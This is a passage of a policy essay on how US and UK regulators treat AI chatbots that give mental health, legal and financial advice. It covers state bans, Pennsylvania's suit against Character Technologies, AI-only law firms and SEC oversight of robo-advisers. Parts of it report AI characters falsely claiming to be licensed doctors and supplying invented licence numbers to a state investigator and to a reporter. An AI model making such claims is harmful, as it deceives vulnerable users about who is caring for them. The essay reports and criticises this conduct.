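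It is harder to tell whether the Act covers general-purpose chatbots. Their developers don't offer them as therapy, and a court could read the definition as covering only services that someone provides for that purpose. But the ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it, and an official could point to many conversations in which the chatbot seemed to provide it. The Act also doesn't specify whether a violation is a product, a user or a conversation, so the maximum penalty for a popular service could be $10,000 or many millions.

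The Act has no exemption for research either, although researchers have already run randomised trials of therapy chatbots. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited research exemption.

Nevada's ban is narrower. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits anyone from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. Providers also may not state or imply that their system can give such care, or that it is a therapist, counsellor or doctor. If the system itself makes such a claim, the provider is liable only if it knowingly caused or programmed the system to make it. Separate provisions bar clinicians from using AI in direct care and public schools from using it to do a counsellor's mental health work.

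The phrase "specifically programmed" in Nevada's rule excludes most general-purpose chatbots. A deployer that rents a model and adds instructions for treating panic disorder has probably programmed it specifically for care, which would break the law. The developer's own chatbot remains legal, even though it will discuss panic attacks with anyone who brings them up. This distinction makes sense only if the specialised product is more dangerous than the general one that people will use in its place. It might be, because users may trust it more or rely on it when they are more seriously ill. But Nevada's rule, like the federal device rules, puts the burden on the company that has probably done the most checking.

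### Bans on the title

Other states allow chatbots to discuss mental health but regulate how they present themselves. California's AB 489, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, extends existing rules on professional titles to AI developers and deployers, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It prohibits advertising and chatbot responses that imply a licensed human is providing the care. The rule also covers general-purpose chatbots. If a user asks whether she is talking to a real psychologist and the chatbot says yes, the developer may face action from the psychology board.

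MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Tennessee and Idaho passed laws in April 2026 against chatbots presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. State laws differ in what they let a company claim. An app that describes itself as "an AI trained in cognitive behavioural therapy" probably complies with California's AB 489, since it does not suggest that a licensed human is involved. In Nevada the same words could break the law by implying that the app can provide professional care.

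Title bans address part of the credence-goods problem. People who can't judge a therapist's advice can still check for a licence, so falsely claiming one does harm. But even after the false claim is removed, users still don't know whether the chatbot is any good.

A 2026 bill by California state senator Steve Padilla would have gone further, letting AI handle administrative work and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set Some Limits*). Moen lists California's AI therapy bill as vetoed.

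### Utah's permission with duties

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates how they operate. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers generative AI that holds conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law does not cover chatbots that only deliver scripted exercises or only match people with human therapists.

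The reasonable-person test makes Utah's definition harder to avoid than Nevada's. Even if a developer states in its terms of service that its general-purpose chatbot is not for therapy, Utah's law could apply if ordinary users reasonably believed that the chatbot could help them manage anxiety.

The duties are light and include no test of whether the chatbot gives good support. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before a user's first conversation, after any gap of seven days and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell users' health information or what they type. It can show advertisements in a conversation if it labels them, but cannot use the conversation to choose them.

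A separate part of the bill comes closer to doing so. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a supplier gains an affirmative defence (a legal answer that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it) by writing a safety policy, filing it with the state, paying a fee and following the policy. The policy must describe how the supplier:

- involves licensed therapists in development and review
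- tests the chatbot before launch and regularly afterwards
- responds in real time when someone is at acute risk of physical harm
- puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit

The full list is longer, but no official has to approve the policy. In effect, the scheme is a voluntary notification with a safe harbour.

The safe harbour protects a supplier only against charges of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law. It doesn't protect a supplier that sells users' messages or one that an injured user sues for negligence.

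Suppliers may also struggle to meet the conditions. They must keep records of the training data, but a supplier that rents a model usually can't describe that data unless the developer cooperates. Their testing must ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human, but there is no agreed measure of that risk. If a therapist's conversations led to serious harm once in 10,000, then by the rule of three a supplier would need about 30,000 test conversations without serious harm to show with 95% confidence that its chatbot was no worse. Few start-ups will do that, and the statute lets them choose an easier test.

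### Therapist, wellness coach or companion

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that guides users through exercises for depression, and has yet to decide what to call it.

Offering a product as an "AI therapist" is illegal in Illinois and Nevada, and using that label would probably break Tennessee's law. The product is also very likely a medical device under federal law.

Renamed a "wellness coach for difficult days", the chatbot looks more like the healthy-lifestyle software that Congress excluded from device regulation. Nevada exempts self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care, but its programming rule depends on what the software does, so the company might have to remove the depression exercises as well as the word "therapist". Illinois exempts self-help "materials", which probably doesn't cover a chatbot that replies to one person's account of her panic attacks.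 The new name may make no difference in Utah, because a reasonable person could still expect the chatbot to help with depression.

Calling an AI product a "companion" brings it under another set of rules. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found such laws in force in New York, California and Hawaii, with nine more states to follow in 2027. New York requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users, at the start of each conversation and every three hours, that the companion is not human. California requires similar safeguards and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Epstein Becker Green dates the California law to July 2027, but that appears to be when operators must start filing annual reports on crisis referrals. These laws require crisis protocols and disclosure, but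 not evidence that talking to the companion helps.

The company's choice of words therefore changes its legal duties a good deal, even though a depressed user may have much the same conversation under any of the three names. Many people never see such a label. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, as the law firm Steptoe notes.

### Pennsylvania against Character Technologies

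Utah's defence matters mainly if states accuse chatbot companies of practising without a licence, as Pennsylvania did on 1 May 2026 when it sued Character Technologies. The company's site, Character.AI, lets users create and talk to fictional characters.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". From the many results he chose "Emilie", a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had exchanged about 45,500 messages or other interactions with it.

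The investigator told the character that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence.

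The state relied on its Medical Practice Act, which long predates chatbots. Brown's *No AI Law, No Problem* points out that the complaint uses no AI statute. The Act prohibits both practising medicine without a licence and holding oneself out as authorised to practise. The state does not have to show that anyone was hurt. Its petition asks the Commonwealth Court to order the company to stop practising medicine unlawfully, and does not seek damages. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that it also wanted a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

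Character Technologies declined to discuss the suit but defended its product in a statement quoted in *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (Downard, 2026). The company said that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that every chat carries a disclaimer telling users to treat what a character says as fiction. It also said it warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. No ruling was known as of early December 2026.

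The company's argument has some force, because an actor who plays a psychiatrist is not practising medicine, even if the script includes a licence number. But an actor doesn't answer a stranger who describes his own symptoms and sincerely asks whether the doctor is licensed in his state. The character's answer to the investigator contradicted the disclaimer and was more specific. The case also raises the question of who made the claim, since a user created the character but the company's model wrote the replies. Newsday reported that the case could help settle whether the federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post also covers chatbots.

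If Pennsylvania wins, the company could probably comply by blocking medical titles and invented licence numbers. The same model could then discuss depression under another character's name. A win would therefore have much the same effect as California's title ban, but without a new statute. In December 2025 the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C., took a far broader position, writing to 13 technology companies that "it is illegal to provide mental health advice without a license", according to Newsday. Taken literally, that would make a general-purpose chatbot's tips on coping with grief illegal. Pennsylvania doesn't need to go that far, because its petition can rest on the false credentials alone.

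False credentials are also much easier to test for than flattery, because an examiner only has to ask a chatbot whether it holds a licence. But Character.AI has more than eighteen million characters, according to the state, and nobody could examine each one before it went live. A check before launch would have to test the platform's general safeguards, perhaps by creating hundreds of doctor characters and asking each for a licence number.

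*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports a small test that a reporter ran a month after the suit. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. On some sites the reporter had to write the doctor's description first, which makes the answers less surprising. Still, the suit against one company had not led these five to fix a fault that anyone could find in a few minutes.

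### Federal review

The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. As of mid-2026, none was for mental health, according to Steptoe. The agency cleared Rejoyn, an app for depression, in 2024, but Rejoyn delivers fixed exercises and lessons and does not generate its own replies.

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The agency asked about hypothetical products, first a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression and then versions sold without a prescription. Without a prescription, no clinician has confirmed the diagnosis and none may be watching for deterioration, so the chatbot would have to recognise by itself that a patient is getting worse. The committee only advises the FDA, and the meeting did not authorise any products.

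The FDA has since opened a way for some companies to offer devices to patients before authorisation. Its TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, covers digital devices for several chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Selected companies can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, potentially including premarket authorisation, while they supply their devices under a Medicare payment programme and report patient outcomes. The pilot is a federal regulatory sandbox, similar to Utah's for Doctronic.

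The FDA has selected Limbic, a British company that makes AI tools for talking-therapy services, for the pilot. The pilot is meant to collect data that could support a finding that Limbic's product is safe or effective, and selection is not itself such a finding. Selection also doesn't waive state law. Illinois's Act has no exemption for products in a federal pilot or for products that the FDA has fully authorised. Unless a court held that federal law overrode the Act's ban, a company with the FDA's permission to treat depression with a chatbot could still be unable to offer it in Illinois.

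## Who may run an AI that gives legal advice?

No American agency reviews legal software before it goes on sale, although the FDA does this for some medical software. The main control is a set of state rules against the *unauthorised practice of law*, which means doing a lawyer's work without a licence. England and Wales reserve only a few legal tasks for licensed people and leave the rest open to anyone, including companies that offer chatbots.

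### Where information becomes advice

Utah's rule shows how much an American ban can cover. According to a draft report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), practising law there means representing another person's interests by applying the law to their facts and circumstances to inform, advise or assist them, or to draft documents for them. Anyone may give general information about rights, procedures and options. Companies count as persons, so a deployer can break the rule and may face civil penalties, a lawsuit by the person harmed or a misdemeanour charge.

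A chatbot can start on the permitted side of this line and cross it one message later. Suppose a tenant asks how repair claims work, and the chatbot gives the general information that tenants usually have to notify the landlord in writing. She then types that she emailed her landlord on 3 March and has heard nothing. If the chatbot replies that her email counts as notice and that she can now file a claim, it has applied the law to her facts. This can happen without anyone at the company choosing it, because users volunteer their circumstances and a language model draws on whatever is in the conversation.

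The deployer could instruct the model to ignore those circumstances, but this would make it less useful to the user. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for regulators, describes a traffic assistant run by the Los Angeles Superior Court. Its use more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up each person's own citation. A family law chatbot that had no access to the facts of a case was accurate only 60% of the time, which made it too unreliable to deploy. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the two tools did different jobs and the first figure measures popularity. Still, it suggests that a legal chatbot is more useful when it takes account of a person's own circumstances, which the rules prohibit.

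Read literally, the rules on unauthorised practice already make some common software unlawful. The Utah working group thought that ChatGPT's advice to people on their own court cases would probably count as unauthorised practice, as would tax software in some states. Nobody proposes to shut down tax software, and prosecutions are uncommon nationwide. Lawyers report unauthorised practice more often than consumers do, which critics take as a sign that the rules protect lawyers.

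Officials may still act against a start-up. Each state writes its own definition of practising law, and most treat unauthorised practice as both a crime and a civil wrong. Bednarz and colleagues explain that state supreme courts usually hold the final authority but delegate daily enforcement to bar committees, disciplinary agencies or a mix of bodies. A firm that wants to sell nationally therefore has no single office to ask. Private parties can sue as well. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI for damages over alleged unauthorised practice, according to EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026). DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", has faced similar suits.

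This uncertainty probably deters careful firms more than careless ones. The Utah group found that some legal services providers with little money avoid AI tools because of it. Lawyers run a much higher risk of regulatory action than technologists when they build or deploy such tools, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) papers. Other firms rely on disclaimers. SixFifty, a legal software company that applied early to Utah's legal sandbox but operates outside it, tells users that its service is not legal advice, that AI can make mistakes, and that attorney-client privilege does not protect what they type. Critics reply that a tool gives legal advice if it applies the law to someone's facts, even if a disclaimer says otherwise.

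### Reserved activities in England and Wales

The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities: appearing in court for someone, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, applying for probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Legal advice is not on the list, so the Act does not restrict who may give it. However, a separate statute limits immigration advice to qualified or registered advisers.

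The tenant start-up could therefore open in Manchester without telling any legal regulator. Its chatbot could read a lease, say whether the landlord was in breach and draft a letter demanding repairs. The company could not pass itself off as a solicitor, and a tenant could still sue it for negligence or rely on consumer law. But the tenant could not complain to the Legal Ombudsman, who deals with authorised providers, and the company would not need the insurance that law firms must have. The company would need authorisation only if it began to conduct the tenant's court case.

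The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law in 2025 after about eight months of review. It was the first purely AI-based firm the regulator had allowed to provide regulated legal services. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded the firm with a quantum physicist. Garfield.Law conducts court cases, and Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reported that its first clients would be businesses chasing unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court.

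Garfield's system guides a client's claim for an unpaid debt through the small claims process as far as trial. It proposes each step and acts only after the client approves. It cannot propose case law, because the SRA regards that as a high-risk area for language models. Before authorising the firm, the SRA also looked at how it would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, the firm must have insurance, and its early claims get closer oversight.

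Client approval stops the system from filing an unwanted claim, but it does little for the quality of the claim, because a café owner who can't tell whether a draft states the law correctly will probably approve it. The ban on proposing case law is a much stronger safeguard. It removes a well-known kind of error and is easy for an examiner to test, and simple debt claims lose little from it because they rarely depend on precedent. Insurance addresses the risk that a small firm causes more harm than it can pay for. The SRA authorises the firm rather than a particular version of its software, so if Garfield changes its language model, its solicitors have to judge whether the new one is good enough.

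In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which began with immigration law. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains that LawFairy encodes the law as decision pathways, so applicants who give the same answers always get the same result. Its founder, Raj Panasar, told the Law Gazette that probabilistic AI is "fundamentally unsuitable for regulated legal work". LawFairy does use generative AI for its interface.

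Like UpDoc, LawFairy puts a conversational interface around a fixed calculation, so it too can go wrong if the interface misreads what the user says. Fixed rules guarantee consistent results, but those results can still be wrong. If LawFairy's lawyers encode a residence requirement incorrectly, every applicant it affects will get the same wrong result until someone notices.

There is little public evidence yet on how either firm's clients have fared. The Legal AI Index, an online tracker, dates LawFairy's launch to April 2026 and lists more than 55 immigration and nationality routes for it. Legal Futures reported that Garfield planned to move into small housing disrepair claims. It would then handle the same disputes as our tenant chatbot, but under a licence. The risk to the tenant doesn't seem to justify this difference, because a tenant can lose as much by following bad advice not to sue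 as by filing a bad claim. The better argument for reserving litigation is that a bad claim also burdens the court and the other side, who never chose the adviser.

### American exemptions

Texas has exempted legal software since 1999. A federal court held that year that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for filling in legal forms, was unauthorised practice of law, and the legislature amended the law within months. The statute is much older than today's chatbots, although the Utah working group calls it recent. It says that publishing or selling "computer software, or similar products" is not practising law if the product states clearly and conspicuously that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. The wording seems broad enough to cover a chatbot, although lawmakers had form-filling programs in mind.

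The tenant start-up could comply by displaying one prominent sentence. It would not have to hire a lawyer, test its answers or buy insurance. This removes most of the legal uncertainty at almost no cost, but does little for the tenant, because the sentence doesn't help her judge the answer she gets. She may well believe a lawyer would be better and use the chatbot anyway because she can't afford one.

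Colorado asks for more and promises less. In September 2025 its Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the state's rules on legal practice, adopted a three-year policy of not prosecuting certain providers that are not lawyers, mainly technology platforms. As the Utah group summarises it, a provider needs:

- a lawyer's supervision or some other quality oversight
- clear notice that it is not a licensed lawyer
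- open privacy practices
- users' acknowledgment of the service's limits
- no evidence of misconduct, such as deceptive claims or harm to consumers

The policy excludes matters involving incarceration, juvenile detention, safety or custody decisions. Jessica Yates, who heads the office, told the Utah group that Colorado first considered changing the definition of legal practice, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026).

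Bednarz and colleagues say that a policy like Colorado's is not a safe harbour, although the Utah draft calls it one. It leaves the underlying law unchanged, gives a company no defence if a customer sues, and does not bind other enforcement bodies or a later regulator. Colorado's policy is like Utah's promise not to pursue Doctronic, except that it covers any provider that meets the conditions. It would not stop a private suit like the one against OpenAI.

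Bednarz and colleagues want such policies to favour tools designed for legal problems, with a narrow scope and some attorney oversight, over general-purpose chatbots. They are probably right that the specialised tools are safer on average, though they concede that evidence on outcomes for consumers is limited. The distinction may change little in practice, because providers of general-purpose chatbots outside the policy are no more likely to be prosecuted than before, and people will keep using those chatbots for legal problems such as eviction.

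A regulator can also vet tools one at a time. It can review a company's description of its product and state in a *no-action letter* that it does not currently intend to take enforcement action. This gives the company a more specific answer than a general policy, but it takes nearly as much work as granting a licence, and the regulator can still change its mind. Close vetting is labour-intensive. For example, in February 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which negotiated the Doctronic agreement, had five staff, at least one of them an expert in machine learning, and three companies in its programme.

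### What Utah learned from its legal sandbox

Utah's Supreme Court has run a separate regulatory sandbox for legal services since August 2020. It allows approved firms to offer services that would otherwise be the unauthorised practice of law, and to have owners who are not lawyers. Law360 reported that the court first authorised the sandbox's core parts for two years. The court now plans to end the sandbox in autumn 2027.

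The court hoped that technology companies would use the sandbox to try services with little or no lawyer involvement. It authorised one such company, which never launched its service and later withdrew. It also approved three companies that offered software-based services with some lawyer involvement: 1Law (personal injury and other matters), Superlegal/Lawgeex (contract review) and Rasa Legal (clearing criminal records). Rasa has since left the sandbox. The sandbox therefore produced no evidence about an AI adviser working without lawyers.

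One reason was timing: the working group estimates that AI became technically good enough for complex legal tasks in 2025, five years after the sandbox opened, and by then people could get it directly from companies that had not asked for permission. Oversight was also understaffed. The office has had two full-time employees for most of its existence, fewer than it started with, and a volunteer board that meets monthly reviews the applications. Neither the office nor the board brought in technology experts. The court changed the sandbox's structure several times, each time making it less attractive to investors. Some firms from outside Utah joined mainly to market themselves and could show little benefit for people in the state.

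As evidence on harm, the group cites research by IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, which found very few complaints per service among the firms with moderate lawyer involvement. But the group warns that early data collection was poor and that ordinary law firms have no comparable reporting system. Complaints would also be rare if clients couldn't recognise bad advice. Hypothetically, if one service in 20 gave wrong advice and one affected client in 200 noticed and complained, the office would receive one complaint for every 4,000 services.

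By early 2026 the court's reviewers had become much less enthusiastic about vetting before launch, which they said took a lot of labour and expertise. A sister group studying who may own law firms listed registration and reporting as a possible replacement for vetting and authorisation. The AI group's August draft went further and recommended exempting legal technology without requiring an application. It opposed keeping the sandbox open for future autonomous advisers, and suggested that the court could work with the state's AI office if such an adviser ever sought a licence.

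The draft rule requires a tool to tell users that it is not an attorney and does not provide the same service as one, that it can make mistakes and does not replace a licensed lawyer's advice, and that what they type is not privileged and could be disclosed in litigation. The warning about privilege may be the most useful, because few people would guess that they need it. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York rejected a claim of attorney-client privilege over conversations with Claude. The law is unsettled, because other courts have protected some AI-assisted preparation under a separate doctrine that covers material people produce for their own lawsuits. Even so, a tenant should know that her messages could be disclosed before she tells the tool that she caused some of the damage herself.

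The draft is weaker on the quality of advice. In February the group cautioned that consumer complaints and lawsuits alone would not be enough to protect users. The August draft acknowledges that people who represent themselves may be unable to afford a lawsuit, yet its exemption would leave users with little other protection. The group had already heard of an Arizona litigant without a lawyer whose AI-generated filing contained more than 1,000 hallucinations. A notice that AI makes mistakes would probably not have prevented this. If the hallucinations were mostly invented cases, a limit like Garfield's ban on proposing case law might have prevented many of them. The most important choice the draft left open seems to be whether to require lawyer involvement, as Colorado does, or to follow Texas.

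### New York's S7263

New York considered the opposite approach. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025, under a title about chatbots "impersonating certain licensed professionals". The bill's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), goes well beyond impersonation and would prohibit a deployer from letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unauthorised practice if a human gave it. The ban would cover law and many other fields, including medicine, nursing, engineering and architecture.

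The bill created no licence that would have exempted a deployer. It required deployers to tell users that they were talking to a chatbot, but this was no defence, so a Texas-style disclaimer would not have protected them. Anyone harmed could have sued for damages. According to the minutes of the Utah group's May 2026 meeting, the bill could have forced Roxanne to close, along with Depositron, a tool that helps tenants recover security deposits.

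Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, argued that a company should be held responsible for a chatbot that impersonates a doctor and makes a patient sick, because a person who did the same would face criminal liability. She pointed to chatbots that had given users false medical licence numbers. She also wrote that people could still get general information and advice from a chatbot that did not present itself as a licensed professional. That is a sensible rule, but her bill applied even to chatbots that never claimed a licence.

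The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), from its AI committee, supported the bill but preferred to start with the professions where health, safety or constitutional rights are most directly at stake. Opponents objected that the bill's title did not match its text. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) warned that the bill might apply even to a doctor using AI to draft clinical notes, and asked lawmakers to limit it to impersonation. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer, argued similarly in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), adding that courts would have to guess what "substantive" meant and that firms would respond by disabling useful features.

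Roberts also objected that the bill exempted developers who license their technology to others, although they control much of what a chatbot says. He is right about a start-up that licenses a model from a developer, because the start-up would have borne all the liability. But he seems wrong to suggest that the exemption would have covered ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers it to the public itself and would have been its deployer.

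The Senate's Internet and Technology Committee approved the bill 6–0 in February 2026, according to StateScoop. On 26 May, the bill's sponsors replaced its central provision with one close to what the Business Council had asked for, according to the amended text from the New York State Senate.

| | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| What a deployer may not do | Let a chatbot give substantive information or advice that would be unauthorised practice from a human | Knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, real or fictitious |
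| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | The attorney general |
| What a deployer could pay | Actual damages, plus legal costs for wilful violations | Up to $15,000 a day |
| If a user deliberately defeats the safeguards | No exception | Deployer not liable |

The narrower version would have worked much like California's title ban. Roxanne could have kept discussing a tenant's repairs as long as it did not pose as a lawyer. But people who lost money because of a chatbot's impersonation could no longer have sued under the bill, and that right to sue had been a large part of Gonzalez's original argument.

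The amended bill did not reach a vote in the Senate. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that it went to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, with no later action as of September. New York's two-year legislative session ends at the close of 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Deployers in New York are still subject to the state's older rules on unauthorised practice, which the amended bill would have left in place.

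## Does financial regulation cover AI advice?

Financial regulators were supervising software that advises the public years before chatbots built on language models existed. *Robo-advisers*, online services that ask clients questions and choose investments by formula, appeared around 2010. In the United States they registered under the same law as human advisers. A company that sells an AI investment adviser there today must register too, and in the United Kingdom it would need a licence. It is much less clear whether these rules cover a general-purpose chatbot that suggests a portfolio.

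### Who counts as an investment adviser

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a firm is an investment adviser if it is in the business of advising others about securities, such as shares and funds, and receives compensation for it. The definition applies to advice given by software as well as by people. Suppose a start-up charges $10 a month for a chatbot that asks about a client's age, savings and attitude to losses, then recommends index funds. The start-up is an investment adviser. If its chatbot only helped people plan a household budget, it would not be one.

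Large advisers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and most of those managing less than about $100 million register with the states. An applicant to the SEC files a form describing its owners, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. The SEC has 45 days to register the firm or begin proceedings to deny registration. Once registered, the firm must keep records, appoint a chief compliance officer, adopt written compliance policies and let the SEC examine it. It owes clients a duty of care, which means giving advice in their best interest based on a reasonable understanding of their circumstances. It also owes them a duty of loyalty, so it cannot put its own interests ahead of theirs.

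The SEC does not test the algorithm, and a firm can register without showing that its recommendations are good. The SEC also sets no general requirement for minimum capital or liability insurance. The Act prohibits advisers from suggesting that registration means the SEC has approved them.

Global Predictions, which makes an AI portfolio tool called PortfolioPilot, went through the same process as human advisers, according to Fox Business' *AI-powered investment platform becomes first non-human financial advisor regulated by SEC*. Its chief executive and chief compliance officer had to pass the Series 65, an exam for people who give investment advice, but nobody examined the software that actually gives the advice. The SEC later penalised the company for false claims about its AI. According to the law firm Baker Botts, these included calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

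In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have regulated the software more directly, by requiring firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they used with investors. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. It now looks at whether firms have governance procedures for monitoring AI, according to Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors’ AI Use*.

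### Lowe v. SEC and the general-purpose chatbot

The Act excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. The leading case concerned Christopher Lowe, whose advisory company lost its SEC registration after he was convicted of offences that included taking a client's money. He kept selling investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that the exclusion covered the newsletters because their advice was impersonal, they contained disinterested commentary rather than promotion, and Lowe did not time them to particular market events.

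A chatbot that explains what an index fund is resembles a publisher. But suppose a user says she is 58, has $200,000 saved and wants to retire at 65, and the chatbot tells her to put half in a named share fund and half in a named bond fund. This advice is tailored to her and goes only to her, so the exclusion for publishers fits it badly.

The developer could more plausibly argue that it is not in the business of giving investment advice, because the user pays for a general tool and could have asked it about thousands of things besides retirement. However, the SEC's staff has long treated a firm as being in the business if it gives specific investment advice on more than rare, isolated occasions, and has counted almost any economic benefit as compensation. On that reading, a subscription chatbot that recommends funds many times a day looks like an investment adviser, and the wording of the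 Act seems to support this. But if the Act were applied this way, a developer would either owe a fiduciary duty to every user who asked about shares or have to block the question.

Free speech protections could also limit the SEC. Three justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case under the First Amendment. Justice White, writing for them, accepted that the state may license people who exercise judgment for a client whose circumstances they know. He wrote that without this personal connection, a licensing rule becomes a restriction on speech. A chatbot that knows the user's age and savings is closer to the adviser the state may license.

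### The rule for internet-only advisers

Since 2002 the SEC has let advisers that work through the internet register with it even if they manage less money than it normally requires. A small online firm can have clients in every state from its first week, and would otherwise have to register state by state.

The SEC narrowed the exemption in 2024. A firm must now have a working interactive website at all times and use it to advise more than one client on an ongoing basis (SEC, 2024). It must also advise all its clients only through the website, whereas the old rule let it advise a few in other ways. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply, and those that no longer qualified had to leave the SEC's register by 29 June, according to the National Law Review.

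The exemption treats a mobile app as a website and requires the advice to come from software that uses information each client has supplied, so the start-up's chatbot should qualify. But if the start-up hires a human adviser to talk clients through the chatbot's recommendations, it could lose the exemption and have to register with the states. The SEC wrote the rule to decide who supervises the firm, but it also gives a small firm a reason to keep human advisers away from clients. Colorado's policy on legal AI and Utah's agreement with Doctronic, by contrast, both reward human oversight.

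### What examiners found in robo-advisers

In November 2021 the SEC's examiners published their findings on firms offering electronic advice. Nearly every firm they examined had received a deficiency letter, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Staff Issues Risk Alert for Advisers*. A deficiency letter lists faults for the firm to correct and is not a penalty. Many conventional advisers receive them too, so the finding doesn't show that electronic advisers were worse than human ones.

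Sidley's *SEC Identifies Deficiencies From Its Electronic Investment Advice Initiative* (2021) groups the faults that examiners found into compliance programmes, portfolio management and marketing. Some firms chose portfolios using only a few facts about the client, and many had no procedure for checking that their algorithms worked as intended. More than a decade after robo-advisers began, examiners were still only suggesting that firms test their advisory software periodically (National Law Review).

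Examiners also found that nearly half of the firms relying on the internet exemption did not qualify for it, and that many could not have registered with the SEC on any other ground. Some had no interactive website. PLANADVISER (2024) quotes the examiners as calling this a common finding "for many years". The SEC had been registering firms on their own word that they qualified, although an official could have checked for a website in a few minutes. A registration process that omits such a simple check is unlikely to stop a firm with a subtly bad algorithm.

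Several robo-advisers have also settled charges with the SEC, usually without admitting or denying its findings:

| Firm and year of settlement | What the SEC found | How long it lasted | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | Said it monitored all accounts for trades that cancel a tax benefit, but did not; such trades occurred in at least 31% of accounts using its tax strategy | More than three years | $250,000 |
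| Charles Schwab, 2022 | Did not tell clients that its own data showed their cash holdings would reduce returns under most market conditions | 2015–2018 | $187 million |
| Betterment, 2023 | Misdescribed its tax service and did not disclose coding errors and other limits; over 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits | 2016–2019 | $9 million |

Clients could hardly have found most of these faults themselves. Wealthfront and Betterment offered *tax-loss harvesting*, which means selling investments that have fallen in value to reduce the client's tax bill. If a coding error stops the software from selling, the client's account still looks normal. Schwab advertised its service as having no advisory fee. Its clients could see their cash, but not that Schwab's bank earned money by lending it out.

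The Schwab case shows why the duty of loyalty matters for software. Schwab's algorithm worked as the firm had designed it, so it would have passed a test for bugs. To find the problem, an examiner would have had to ask why the portfolios held so much cash and who gained from it.

Registration led to the 2021 findings, because the SEC routinely examines only registered firms. It is less clear whether registration brought the settled cases to light, because an SEC investigation can also begin with a complaint or a tip. Sometimes a competitor notices a problem first. Adam Nash, who was then or had recently been Wealthfront's chief executive, publicly criticised the cash holdings in Schwab's service when it launched in March 2015, seven years before the settlement. The Act's main fraud provisions also cover unregistered advisers, so the SEC could have brought much of each case even if the firms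 had not been registered.

Registration lets the SEC read firms' records and examine firms in person, but in the early 2020s it examined only about 15% of registered advisers a year. If it had chosen them at random, a firm would have had a 61% chance of going three years without an examination. The SEC focuses on riskier firms, so the figure for robo-advisers may be lower. Still, faults that lasted about three years are roughly what one would expect when examinations are occasional.

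### Authorisation in the United Kingdom

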